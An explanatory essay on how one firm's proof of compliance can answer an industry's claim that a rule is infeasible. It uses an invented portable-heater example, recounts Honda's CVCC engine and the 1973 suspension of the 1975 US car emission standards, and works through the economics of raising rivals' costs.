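# Using one firm's proof of compliance to answer an industry's claim that a rule is infeasible

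## What an infeasibility claim says and what would answer it

When a government proposes a stricter safety or environmental rule, firms often respond with an infeasibility claim. They say that a firm or the whole industry cannot meet the rule at all, or cannot do so by the deadline, at a bearable cost, in every firm, or without spoiling the product. Sometimes one firm produces evidence to the contrary, called a feasibility demonstration, such as a tested product or a commitment to sell one. Examples include Honda's engine in the dispute over the 1975 American car emission standards and DuPont's announcements about substitutes in the dispute over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

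These claims matter most under technology forcing, which *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave 2007) defines as when a regulator mandates a standard that existing technology cannot meet. Firms must then develop the means to comply. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous American case. The Act required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90 percent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the rules allowed for 1970 models. The carmakers' fight over that deadline reached the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., whose decision in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) remains a good guide to how such arguments run. The judges quoted a health secretary's 1967 complaint that the state of the art tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand."

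Much regulation is less ambitious than a technology-forcing standard. For toxic air pollutants from existing plants, the EPA (the US Environmental Protection Agency) must require at least the performance that the best 12 percent of similar sources already achieve, so some firms comply before the rule exists. Under a technology-forcing standard, perhaps no firm does. The industry may then be right that it cannot comply on the day the rule is adopted, and the dispute is over what firms could do by the day it takes effect.

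Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, distinguish two ways of forcing technology. The regulator can set a result, such as grams of pollutant per mile, and let firms choose the method, or it can require a particular device that engineers have not yet perfected. Either way, the regulator must know a good deal about the technology and the industry's capacity to innovate. A regulator that misjudges either can push firms into needless expense or work that never reaches the goal.

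### Why the regulator has to ask the firms

The industry holds most of that knowledge. A public agency can study how a pollutant affects health, or hire academics to do so. But firms own the production line, and they learn in the ordinary course of business what a change to it would cost, how long it would take and what else it would disrupt. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) describes how David Kessler, as head of the US Food and Drug Administration, had his chemists investigate whether cigarette makers were adding nicotine. The chemists repeated their tests of tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing useful, and Kessler learned far more from sources within the industry.

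An agency also cannot simply order firms to disclose what they know. It needs authority from the legislature and has to know what to ask for, and a firm compelled to answer rarely volunteers anything beyond the question. Firms share an interest in staying silent, though one that could comply more cheaply than its rivals may gain by speaking. Some firms do not know how they could comply, so they can sincerely claim that a rule is infeasible and be wrong. As Coglianese and colleagues observe, a firm has little reason to look for a solution that regulators would then press it to adopt.

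In 1972 five vehicle makers asked the EPA to suspend the 1975 standards for one year, a request Congress had allowed. The agency had data on 500 test vehicles, 384 run by vehicle makers and 116 by makers of catalysts and other emission controls. The head of the EPA complained that the firms had used differing test procedures, had seldom explained their adjustments to the engines, and in most cases had not repeated a test even when the result looked odd. *Establishing the State of the Art*, by the historian Lee Vinsel, describes the technological assessments and hearings through which the agency built up its own knowledge between 1972 and 1975.

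### Five claims about one product

An invented example helps distinguish the claims. Suppose that five firms together sell a million portable gas heaters a year at $200 each, and that every heater emits 100 milligrams of carbon monoxide an hour. A regulator proposes a limit of 10 milligrams an hour, to take effect in three years. Each heater would have to meet the limit for 5,000 hours of use. The trade association calls the limit infeasible. Alder, the smallest firm, sells 50,000 heaters a year. It has built a heater with a new burner and measured its emissions at 8 milligrams an hour.

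| What the trade association may mean | Evidence from Alder that would refute it | Evidence from Alder that would leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all: no heater can stay under 10 milligrams | One heater that passes the official test throughout 5,000 hours | A reading of 8 milligrams from a new heater |
| Not by the deadline: retooling takes five years | Tools on order, a contract to deliver within three years, and a schedule that a rival starting today could follow | A durable prototype with no production plan |
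| Not at a bearable cost: the change adds $120 to each heater | A binding offer to sell the burner to any firm for $15, with proof that fitting it costs little | An engineer's estimate, or a price that Alder subsidizes |
| Not by every firm or at full scale: the other four firms cannot follow | Passing results from rivals' heaters with Alder's burner inside, and a supplier under contract for a million burners | 50,000 complying heaters of Alder's own |
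| Not without spoiling the product: a clean heater takes 15 minutes to warm a room instead of 5 | Side-by-side trials in which Alder's clean heater warms the room in 5 | A pass on the emission test alone |

"Not at all" is the strongest claim and the easiest to refute, because one counterexample is enough. But the counterexample has to meet the whole standard. In 1972 one test car had emissions within the 1975 limits, but no car had met them after 50,000 miles, the useful life over which Congress required compliance. The EPA estimated emissions at that mileage by multiplying emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. For Ford's cars it used factors of about 0.8, which assumed that emissions would fall with age. The National Academy of Sciences, whose study Congress had ordered, used 2.5. Alder's heater emits 8 milligrams when new. Multiplying that by 0.8 gives 6.4 milligrams, while multiplying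 it by 2.5 gives 20, twice the limit. Only running the heater for 5,000 hours would show whether it still complies after that much use.

In a deadline claim, the industry accepts that the technology works but says it needs more time. Carmakers needed about two years to prepare tools and factories for a new model. General Motors argued that only technology that already existed when it applied for the delay should count. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because engineers could keep improving a design during those two years, and the EPA could allow for that as long as it had reasons for its forecast. For the heater, a delivery contract is good evidence that Alder can meet the deadline, but how much it shows about other firms depends on when Alder began. If Alder has been working on the burner for four years, a rival who starts today may well need more than three.

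A claim that a rule costs too much combines a cost figure with a judgment that the figure is too high, and one firm can supply only the figure. If compliance costs $15 a heater, the rule costs about $15 million a year across the market; at $120 a heater, it costs about $120 million. Whether either sum is too high depends on the law and on what the rule is worth. American courts have accepted large costs. In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. OSHA* (2017), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) limits on workers' exposure to silica dust, which had an estimated cost of more than $1 billion a year, according to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor.

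One firm's demonstration is weakest against the claim that other firms cannot do the same. Alder's 50,000 heaters are 5 percent of the market. Its burner may not fit a rival's larger model, and perhaps nobody can make a million of them. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Rule Making in Action* says more generally that equipment that suits large modern plants may be wrong for older or smaller ones. The EPA faced this problem in the car case. General Motors had done little testing of the most effective type of catalyst, so the agency took emissions from GM cars without a catalyst and applied to them the results that one supplier's device had achieved, mostly on Fords. The court could find no explanation of why the device should work as well in one maker's cars as in another's.

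But even if this claim is true, it may not defeat the rule, because the law may not require that every firm be able to comply. The test for the 1975 car standards was whether complying technology could meet basic demand, meaning the number of new cars the US market needed that year. The D.C. Circuit accepted that buyers might have fewer models and engines to choose from, but it wanted the EPA to establish that factories could switch enough production to complying cars. In the silica case, OSHA only had to show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm could comply in most of its operations, and objections from foundries, hydraulic fracturing companies and builders did not overturn the rule.

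The complaint about a spoiled product needs different evidence, because an emission test does not measure what buyers care about. The National Academy expected the 1975 control systems to make cars stall and hesitate after a cold start, and thought that some of the equipment could raise fuel use noticeably. The judges took this seriously, partly because drivers who disliked the new cars would keep their older, dirtier ones. Trials can measure warm-up times and stalling, but they cannot settle what counts as part of the product, which is the central question in some disputes. The Environmental Law Reporter's *American Gas Ass'n v. United States Department of Energy* (2025) summarizes a challenge to efficiency standards that, in the industry's view, would drive one type of furnace and water heater off the market. E&E News's *DC Circuit backs DOE efficiency rules for furnaces, water heaters*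 explains that energy law forbids standards that compromise a product's "performance characteristics" or "features." Two judges accepted the Department of Energy's view that the way an appliance vents its exhaust is neither. The third, Neomi Rao, thought that Congress had meant to protect venting through an ordinary chimney, and Facilities Dive reports that she also objected to the cost of installing the replacement furnace, $1,345 compared with $801. The industry asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) followed, so the 2025 ruling may not be final.

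Alder has to answer all these claims with the same heater, because it could reach 8 milligrams by halving the heat output or fitting a $90 burner. If it shows the regulator one prototype that is clean, another that is cheap and a third that warms the room quickly, it has refuted only the claim that no heater can meet the limit.

### Who decides, and who has to prove what

A legislature can rule out the infeasibility argument altogether. The 1970 Clean Air Act gave the states three years to meet the national air quality standards that protect health. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976) that the EPA could not reject a state's plan for being infeasible, even if the state chose to force companies to develop new technology at the risk of losing an industry. The St. Louis electric company that brought the case could still raise its difficulties with the state agency,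 ask for a variance (a temporary exemption for a particular source) or go to the state courts. Another power company's proof of compliance would matter there too, but mainly in deciding how much time one plant should get to comply.

Elsewhere the legislature sets a test and has an agency apply it. Congress let the EPA grant the carmakers' suspension only on four conditions. The delay had to be essential to the public interest or welfare, and the applicant had to have made every effort in good faith. The applicant also had to establish that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough. Finally, neither the National Academy's study nor any other information before the agency could indicate that the technology was available, so rivals and suppliers could oppose a suspension by submitting evidence that it was.

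When the carmakers went to court, the D.C. Circuit divided the burden of proof. The carmakers had to present evidence first because they held the data, and their tests showed that no car had complied for 50,000 miles. The EPA then had to show that its contrary prediction rested on a reliable method, and the judges found that it had not done so. They also weighed the harm a mistake could do. If the EPA refused the delay and then had to relax the standard at the last minute, the company that had tooled up to comply would suffer for it. The court sent the matter back to the agency for a new decision within 60 days.

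Other statutes assign the initial burden of proof differently. OSHA must itself show that its rules are feasible. For new power plants, the EPA must rely on technology that is "adequately demonstrated." The Institute for Policy Integrity's *EPA's Long History of Forward Looking Standards Under Section 111* uses court decisions since the 1970s to argue that a technology can qualify before it is in widespread use. Judges often give agencies some leeway on technical points. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *D.C. Circuit Splits on Application of Loper Bright to Furnace Regulations* says the majority in the furnace case did so even after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

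These differences affect how much one firm's success proves. A single complying product may be enough to defeat the claim of an industry that must prove no technology exists, but an agency that must prove the typical firm can comply will need more evidence.

### The order of the work

Anyone who wants to answer an infeasibility claim with a demonstration has five jobs, and doing them in order saves wasted effort.

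1. Sort the claim. Press the trade association until "infeasible" becomes "five years instead of three" or "$120 a heater." If it disputes only the price, a further prototype is no use to anyone.
2. Find a firm that can comply and will say so. This may be a competitor, a foreign manufacturer or a supplier of parts. Ask why it is willing: Alder may simply expect the rule to hurt its rivals more than itself.
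3. Check the result. An independent laboratory should choose the heaters, run the official test for the full 5,000 hours, and record heat output and warm-up time along with the carbon monoxide.
4. Show that others can copy it. Put the burner into the best-selling heater of a larger firm, then find out who owns the patents, what a license costs and how many burners suppliers can make.
5. Write the rule to fit the evidence. If the burner passes in small heaters and fails in large ones, the regulator can hold small heaters to 10 milligrams in three years and give large ones a later date, with reasons on record for a court to examine.

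## Honda's engine and the 1975 American emission standards

The Clean Air Act limited 1975 cars to 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and the American carmakers said they could not comply in time. In 1972 Honda, a motorcycle company that had only recently started making cars, met both limits with a new engine called the CVCC. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, argued that this disproved the carmakers' claim, and the story is still often told that way. But in April 1973 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, accepted that Honda's engine worked and still gave the other carmakers an extra year to comply.

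### How the engine worked

A gasoline engine needs about 14.7 parts of air to burn one part of fuel completely. Engines of the 1960s usually ran on a richer mixture, with less air, because a lean mixture burns unsteadily. Some of the fuel therefore didn't burn completely and left the engine as carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. A leaner mixture would be cleaner if the engine could light it reliably.

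Honda built a stratified-charge engine, in which the mixture of fuel and air is rich in one place and lean in another. *Potential of Spark-Ignition Internal-Combustion Engines Passing Emission Certification for 1975 and 1976*, a chapter of the National Academy of Sciences' February 1973 report to Congress, explains how it works. Each cylinder has a small extra chamber, the prechamber, which contains the spark plug. A rich mixture enters the prechamber through a third valve, while a separate carburetor feeds a lean mixture into the main chamber. The spark lights the rich mixture, and the flame spreads into the lean one. The lean mixture burns slowly, which keeps down nitrogen oxides (the third regulated pollutant) and gives the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons time to burn inside the cylinder.

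Honda's CVCC kept the block, pistons and spark plugs of an ordinary engine and changed only the cylinder head, the carburetor, and the manifolds that carry gases in and out. Detroit's automakers planned to keep their existing engines and clean the exhaust with a catalytic converter, a device that burns off pollutants on a coated surface. Leaded gasoline ruins these converters. The CVCC didn't need one, so it could run on either leaded or unleaded gasoline.

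### Why Honda developed it

Honda formed a ten-person research group on air pollution in 1965 and soon expanded it into a laboratory of about thirty. Honda's *Introducing the CVCC*, a company history based partly on the engineers' recollections, says that they knew little at first and had an instrument for measuring carbon monoxide but none for the other two pollutants. Soichiro Honda, the founder, thought that the new rules gave Honda, the newest carmaker, a chance to start level with its competitors. He told the engineers to keep the ordinary piston engine because the company could not afford to scrap its factory.

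The laboratory looked at the methods other companies were trying. Catalysts wore away with the car's vibration or burned up. Thermal reactors, which burn the exhaust a second time, needed a richer mixture, so they used more fuel. Tasku Date, who directed the research, concluded that Honda would never catch up by repeating its competitors' work. Some diesel engines had prechambers, and Soviet researchers were trying them in gasoline engines to save fuel or use a lower grade of it, but Date's team knew of nobody using them to control pollution. The team put a spark plug into a small diesel and tested it from December 1969 to February 1970. Honda had no water-cooled car engine of its own, so it used Nissan engines for the next tests and learned early that the method worked in another firm's engine.

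Soichiro Honda told the press in February 1971 that the company had the prospect of meeting the 1975 standards and would begin production in 1973. The engineers were still unsure how to supply the fuel, and no car had passed a test, so a regulator could have made little use of the announcement. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the first car passed in the spring of 1972. One of the engineers later explained that the founder had announced the engine early because the engineers would never have admitted it was finished.

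Honda presented the engine in full in Tokyo in October 1972, by which time the company had some 230 patent applications pending. Honda said that other carmakers could build the engine in their existing factories, since it differed from an ordinary one mainly in part of the cylinder head, and that they would not need catalysts.

### What the tests found

The National Academy's report gives the results of Honda's own tests up to November 1972. The figures below are in grams per mile, and "low mileage" means the car was nearly new.

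| Car | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Average of 25 Hondas with the CVCC, low mileage | 0.23 | 2.41 | 0.95 |
| Average of 25 Hondas with an improved CVCC, low mileage | 0.21 | 2.33 | 0.75 |
| Honda no. 1006 after 50,000 miles | 0.26 | 2.6 | 0.99 |
| Honda no. 2033 after 50,000 miles | 0.21 | 2.2 | 0.93 |
| Honda no. 2034 after 50,000 miles | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.70 |

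The three cars that had run 50,000 miles are the most important, because in May 1972 no manufacturer had kept a car within the limits for that distance. Honda had fitted improved engines to two of them during the test, so their final readings understate the original design's emissions. Its engineers therefore estimated that the earlier engines would have emitted about 0.25 grams of hydrocarbons and 2.7 grams of carbon monoxide at 50,000 miles, still within the limits. Hydrocarbon emissions rose by 6 to 16 percent over the full distance. The Academy's report also has results for two of Ford's test fleets with catalysts. Average hydrocarbon emissions rose by about 59 percent between 4,000 and 36,000 miles in one fleet, and by about 18 percent in the other, whose cars had two catalysts each.

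Honda's cars also met the standards with room to spare. The National Academy of Sciences was struck by how little emissions varied from car to car, with a standard deviation of 10 to 15 percent of the average. At 15 percent, the hydrocarbon limit was about five standard deviations above the average of the first 25 cars, and the carbon monoxide limit was nearly three above. For mass-produced cars with ordinary engines, the standard deviation was about 30 percent. The comparison favors Honda because its cars were prototypes, but most of them would have passed even with 30 percent variation.

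After the October announcement, the EPA asked to test the engine. Honda sent three cars, one of which had completed 50,000 miles, to the agency's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which tested them from 7 to 14 December 1972. Austin (1972) wrote the agency's report, *An evaluation of three Honda compound vortex controlled combustion (CVCC) powered vehicles*. Ruckelshaus later confirmed that every Honda his staff had tested met the 1975 standards "with ease." These were not yet the cars Honda meant to sell. Ken Mizoguchi, Honda's representative at Ann Arbor, recalled that the engines were in Nissan Sunny bodies because Honda had no car big enough for them, and that the team added sandbags to increase the weight. The EPA continued to test the design as it developed. In September 1973 it asked to borrow a Civic, Honda's new small car, and Honda lent it two for the tests reported in *Evaluation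 of two Honda automobiles powered by 91 CID Stratified Charge CVCC*.

The engine also did well on cost and product quality. The National Academy of Sciences found a slight loss of power, essentially unchanged fuel economy and no harm to the way the car drove. Honda engineers Date, Yagi and Ishizuya (1974), in *Research and Development of the Honda CVCC Engine*, credited the design with better fuel economy. In a letter to Congress, the National Academy of Sciences (1973) estimated that a car with such an engine would cost about $70 a year more to own than a 1970 car, counting purchase, maintenance and fuel, and that a car with a single catalyst would cost about $225 a year more. Much of the difference between the two came from the extra fuel it expected catalyst cars to burn, which was probably too pessimistic. General Motors testified a month after the letter that catalysts would cause no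 loss of fuel economy, and Ruckelshaus found no significant evidence of a loss above 3 or 4 percent.

### Would it work in a large American car?

Honda's test engine had a capacity of 2 liters, about a third the size of the V8 in many full-sized Chevrolets. Honda first answered doubts about size by converting the engine of a Chevrolet Vega, GM's small car. As sold, the Vega that Honda tested emitted 2.13 grams of hydrocarbons and 10.6 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. A Vega with the CVCC system emitted 0.26 and 2.9 grams, which met both limits at low mileage. These were again Honda's own results, and the Vega's engine was only slightly larger than Honda's.

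In popular accounts, Richard Gerstenberg, the chairman of General Motors, dismissed Honda's design as suitable for "some little toy motorcycle engine" and useless for GM's cars. Curbside Classic's *1973 Chevrolet Impala Sport Coupe* (2016), a post on a website about old cars, quotes the remark without naming a speech, interview or newspaper. Another post on the site does the same, and BangShift, also a car website, tells much the same story. The remark has no traceable source from 1973. Its wording is also a little suspicious. Gerstenberg supposedly said he had looked at the design, but GM told the EPA in March 1973 that Honda had not yet explained exactly how it worked. He could have spoken later that year, but the quotation is not reliable evidence of what GM thought.

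In April 1973, Ruckelshaus saw no clear assurance that Honda's engine would work in larger cars, although he found the early reports encouraging. Honda had presented the first results from a full-sized Chevrolet at the March hearings. It then announced a second successful conversion in a press release, but the EPA had not verified that claim when Ruckelshaus made his decision.

Honda later gave the EPA a large car to test. The company bought a 1973 Chevrolet Impala with a 5.7-liter V8, flew it to Japan, and fitted the engine with new cylinder heads, a new intake manifold and an extra carburetor for the prechambers, while keeping the factory's main carburetor. The car had covered about 3,000 miles when it reached Ann Arbor. The EPA reported its results in *An evaluation of a 350 CID Compound Vortex Controlled Combustion (CVCC) powered* (October 1973).

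According to Curbside Classic's summary of the report, the Impala met the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, even though its small carburetor flooded during testing. It kept its original power but emitted more nitrogen oxides than the standard Impala. The Clean Air Act's 1976 limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.4 grams. Conventional engines could not get close to that without a special catalyst, so this Impala, which emitted more than the standard model, far exceeded the limit.

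The effect on fuel economy is harder to judge. The website's writer thought the converted car's mileage was equal to the original's or slightly better, but a reader pointed to figures in the report that suggested otherwise. At a steady 45 miles per hour, the standard car got 19.3 miles per gallon and the converted car got 14.7. Their rear axles had different gear ratios, which may explain part of the gap.

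The Impala test was therefore evidence against the claim that the design could not cut a big V8's emissions enough. But nobody had yet run such a car for 50,000 miles, and the test came six months after the decision it might have influenced.

### Ruckelshaus's decision of 11 April 1973

Ruckelshaus had refused the carmakers' requests for a suspension in May 1972, and in February 1973 the appeals court told him to decide again. He held more than two weeks of hearings in March. Only Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, testified that they could meet the 1975 limits. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), a record of the hearings at which he presented his ruling to senators, includes the ruling in full.

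He divided the question of whether the technology was available into three parts. Enough models had to pass certification, the official testing of prototypes required before a car can be sold. Factories had to be able to produce those models in sufficient numbers. And the emission controls had to work acceptably once customers were driving the cars.

On the first point, he found that three kinds of engine could meet the limits without Detroit's catalysts: Honda's stratified-charge engine, the rotary engine and the light diesel. None could meet more than a fraction of basic demand by 1975. The rotary engine, which Toyo Kogyo had developed, used 15 to 17 percent more fuel than a conventional one, and he worried that large numbers of diesels would cause soot and smell. He thought much better of Honda's engine and did not dispute the National Academy's view that it was superior technology.

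But he estimated that other manufacturers would need considerably more than five years to convert their equipment, even if they all chose the CVCC that day. Ford thought that widespread use could not begin before 1978 and that a complete changeover would take a decade, and Chrysler agreed. Both had asked for the delay, so a regulator would have been right to treat their estimates with caution. But Honda, which had every reason to say the opposite, also thought that no American car could be built with its system by 1975. GM was apparently exploring whether it could meet that date for the Vega with parts imported from Japan.

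The remaining option was the ordinary engine with a catalyst. The EPA predicted which models would pass, using a method designed to satisfy the court, and concluded that the industry could certify cars representing at least 66 percent of its sales. The figure was 93 percent for General Motors, 55 percent for Ford, 26 percent each for American Motors and International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. These were cautious minimums, but Ruckelshaus did not think 66 percent was enough to meet basic demand.

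Ruckelshaus worried more about production. The industry expected to sell at least ten million cars in the 1975 model year, and neither the carmakers nor the catalyst makers had ever mass-produced catalytic converters. To save time, the carmakers had ordered machinery while they were still designing the parts it would make. GM's witnesses expected serious problems that they could not foresee in detail, and two catalyst suppliers agreed. Ruckelshaus thought mass production was feasible, but he feared that a shortage of parts or a fault on the assembly line could suddenly stop production and put people out of work. He called this risk the decisive consideration.

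On the third point he sided against the carmakers. They had reported high rates of catalyst failure, but his staff found that even melted or broken catalysts often still removed most of the pollution.

The National Academy also feared that if the industry committed itself to catalysts, it would keep making them for years instead of switching to something better, such as Honda's engine. By this reasoning, Honda's success was an argument for delay, because an extra year might give the other firms time to adopt the better design. Ruckelshaus rejected this argument. He thought strict limits would bring the better engine into use sooner, because Honda's rivals would copy it once it began to win customers.

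He granted the suspension for one year and set two weaker interim standards. All figures in the table are again in grams per mile.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without emission controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim limit for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California limit for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
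| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The national limits cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to about half of what the 1974 rules allowed, and Ruckelshaus believed that most models could meet them without a catalyst. He judged that every new passenger car in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, would need a catalyst. The state had proposed a carbon monoxide limit of 17 grams, but he set it at 9 to make sure that manufacturers would have to use catalysts.

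Ford and GM had suggested introducing catalysts in California first. Ruckelshaus preferred this to a single intermediate limit for the whole country, under which the firms with the cleanest engines might have avoided catalysts while the least advanced firms would have had to introduce them on most of their cars. With separate limits for California, every manufacturer would gain production experience with catalysts on part of its range, and a production failure would do less damage.

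Both sides objected to the decision. Time reported that Nader called it a capitulation to the industry, while Gerstenberg said he was "dismayed" and Henry Ford II promised to look for ways to get the limits softened.

### Did Honda prove Detroit wrong?

Nader had made his case in two newspaper columns before the decision. In the first, *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…*, he wrote that two small Japanese companies had already done what Detroit said it could not do by 1975. He cited the 50,000-mile results for Honda and Mazda and mentioned the converted Vega. In the second, *The California Emission Experiment*, he added Mercedes and its diesel, and called the foreign engines cheaper and more durable than Detroit's.

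He was right that it was technically possible to meet the limits. After December 1972, anyone who still claimed that no car could meet them was wrong. Honda's engine also weakened the argument that a clean car had to be expensive or unpleasant to drive.

By March 1973, however, the carmakers were relying more on other arguments. Nader himself wrote that they expected their cars to pass certification but now warned that catalysts would fail in use or halt the assembly lines. He may have overstated how much they had conceded, since Ruckelshaus recorded that every manufacturer still denied that catalysts were ready. A few dozen small Japanese cars could not show whether American factories could build ten million compliant cars two years later. Date recalled that the EPA asked at the hearing whether Honda could supply engines to a company like GM. Honda could not, and Date found the experience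 frustrating.

Nader had a better argument about blame. The American firms had known since the 1950s that exhaust contributed to smog, and he accused them of conspiring to hold back equipment that would reduce emissions. Honda had started in 1965 with ten people, so it is fair to ask what GM could have built in the same time. The answer affects whether the firms had made every effort in good faith, as the law required before a suspension, but not how many clean cars they could make for 1975.

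The most damaging evidence against the Detroit carmakers' claim that they could not meet the 1975 standards came from General Motors. By March 1973, six of its catalyst-equipped cars had completed 50,000 miles. Three finished within the 1975 limits, two more came close, and GM's witness said the company was learning fast. The cars' design was nearly a year old, and GM was the manufacturer whose ability to comply mattered most to meeting basic demand for cars.

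Events in 1975 also cast doubt on the fears about production. Ruckelshaus had expected catalysts on only about 10 percent of the cars sold outside California. GM fitted them to 85 percent of its cars, according to a *Science* article by Constance Holden that Senator Muskie put into the Congressional Record (Muskie, 1975, *Clean Air Act*). GM had told the government in 1973 that this was out of the question, but Holden wrote that the company was now delighted with the catalysts. Engineers could tune the engine for fuel economy and leave the catalyst to remove the pollution. GM had introduced catalysts across most of its range in a single year, the step its witnesses had warned against.

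This does not prove that Ruckelshaus should have refused the suspension. The 1975 cars had to meet only the interim standards, which Holden put at 83 percent of the way to the final goal. GM was also the strongest of the applicants, so its success with catalysts does not show whether Chrysler could have certified its cars at 0.41 and 3.4 grams.

### What became of the limits and the engine

Toyota was the first to license the CVCC, followed by Ford, Chrysler and Isuzu. In April 1973 GM had seemed the closest of the American firms to an agreement, but Honda does not name it as a licensee. The licenses had little effect on American cars. According to Curbside Classic, Ford experimented with the system and Chrysler did even less.

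Honda's own car with the new engine, the CVCC Civic, reached American buyers in the 1975 model year. A 1974 Civic with an ordinary engine had done well in Japanese tests but failed its first official test at Ann Arbor, passing on the second attempt. Honda's engineers found that the two laboratories differed in altitude and in the spacing of the rollers under the wheels, and that American drivers used the gas pedal differently. They reproduced the EPA's conditions before submitting the CVCC Civic, which passed in November 1974. The EPA also gave it the top rating for fuel economy, which it kept through the 1978 model year.

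The original limits took effect much later. Ruckelshaus's suspension delayed them to 1976, and in 1974 Congress postponed them to 1977. The carmakers then asked for another year and pressed for a five-year freeze. Russell Train, by then head of the EPA, granted the extra year in March 1975. Congress rewrote the schedule in 1977, and the limit of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons applied to 1980 models, five years late. The carbon monoxide limit of 3.4 grams followed with the 1981 models, although the EPA could exempt some engines for up to two more years.

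By then the industry was turning to the three-way catalyst, which removes all three pollutants at once. It works properly only when the mixture is very close to 14.7 parts of air to one of fuel, and a sensor in the exhaust helps to hold it there. The CVCC was clean because it ran much leaner, at around 20 to one, so adding a three-way catalyst would not have given Honda the same benefit. The CVCC's difficulty was with nitrogen oxides. In 1972 Honda had brought one car down to 0.43 grams, but its other cars emitted roughly twice as much, and the Impala emitted more than the standard model. Once electronic fuel injection allowed precise control of the mixture, the three-way catalyst could reduce nitrogen oxides further than the prechamber could, and Honda gave up the CVCC too.

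## Finding a firm with a reason to show that compliance is possible

Honda, as a newcomer to carmaking, had something to gain from strict limits, but most firms in a regulated industry have more to lose. A firm that proves it can comply makes the rule more likely, and then has to pay to comply with it. It will usually keep quiet unless the rule would cost its competitors much more, or it has something to sell to the firms that must comply. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a firm supports a rule because it burdens competitors more.

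### How a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) is the standard analysis. Writing about antitrust law, Salop and Scheffman compared two ways a firm can harm its competitors. A firm that cuts its prices to drive others out loses money at first and may never recover it. If it can instead raise its competitors' costs, it can increase its price or gain market share at once, even if no competitor leaves. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out competitors at almost no cost to the firm that favors it.

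In their model, one large firm sets the price. Many small firms accept that price and keep producing until another unit would cost more to make than it would sell for. When a rule raises the small firms' costs they produce less, and the price goes up. The large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit, which happens when

ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × η)) > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, and ΔAC is the increase in the large firm's average cost. The large firm's market share is σ, while ε and η measure how strongly buyers and the small firms respond to a change in price. Suppose the large firm has half the market, ε is 1 and η is 2. If the rule adds $30 per unit to the small firms' costs, the price rises by $15, so the large firm gains only if it can comply for less than $15 per unit.

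The gain disappears if buyers can easily do without the product, because then the price cannot rise. The gain also depends on the kind of cost the rule imposes. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concerns variable costs, which a firm pays on every unit. A one-time bill for new tooling doesn't change a competitor's cost of making its next heater, so the price may not rise unless the bill is large enough to drive some firms out.

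Salop and Scheffman thought such strategies usually harm the public, but they counted only firms' profits and the benefit to buyers. A safety or environmental rule also benefits people who never buy the product. A regulator can therefore welcome evidence from a firm that hopes to burden its competitors, as long as the regulator counts the higher price among the rule's costs.

### Alder's profits with and without the rule

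To see when speaking up pays, suppose that Alder, the firm with the clean burner, shares the heater market with one competitor, Birch. A heater costs either firm $140 to make. Each sells 500,000 a year at $200 and earns $30 million. The price falls by $12 for every extra 100,000 heaters on the market, and each firm chooses how many to make in light of what the other is making. Economists call this Cournot competition. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, gives the formula for a firm's profit in such a market:

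profit = (a − 2c + r)² / 9b

The firm's cost per heater is c and its rival's is r. The price at which nobody would buy a heater is a, here $320, and the price falls by b, here $0.00012, for each extra heater.

Complying with the 10-milligram limit costs Alder $15 a heater. The table shows what happens as Birch's cost of compliance goes up.

| Birch's cost of compliance, per heater | Price | Alder's yearly profit | Birch's yearly profit |
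|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $200.00 | $30.0 million | $30.0 million |
| $15 | $210.00 | $25.2 million | $25.2 million |
| $30 | $215.00 | $30.0 million | $16.9 million |
| $60 | $225.00 | $40.8 million | $5.2 million |
| $120 | $237.50 | $56.7 million | Birch stops making heaters |

Alder breaks even when compliance costs Birch $30, twice what it costs Alder, because the price then rises by $15, just enough to cover Alder's own cost. If Birch could comply for $20, Alder would still lose about $3.2 million a year despite its $5 advantage. The break-even point is lower in a market with more firms, because more of the industry's extra cost reaches the price. With five firms that start out equal, Alder would break even if compliance cost each of the others $18.75.

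Alder earns these profits only if the rule is adopted, so it also has to consider whether its evidence would change the regulator's mind. If compliance costs Birch $60, the rule is worth $10.8 million a year to Alder. Suppose testing the burner and presenting the results costs $2 million. Counting only the first year's gain, Alder should do so if it raises the chance of the rule by at least about 18.5 percentage points. If the regulator is almost certain to adopt the rule anyway, Alder doesn't need to spend the money.

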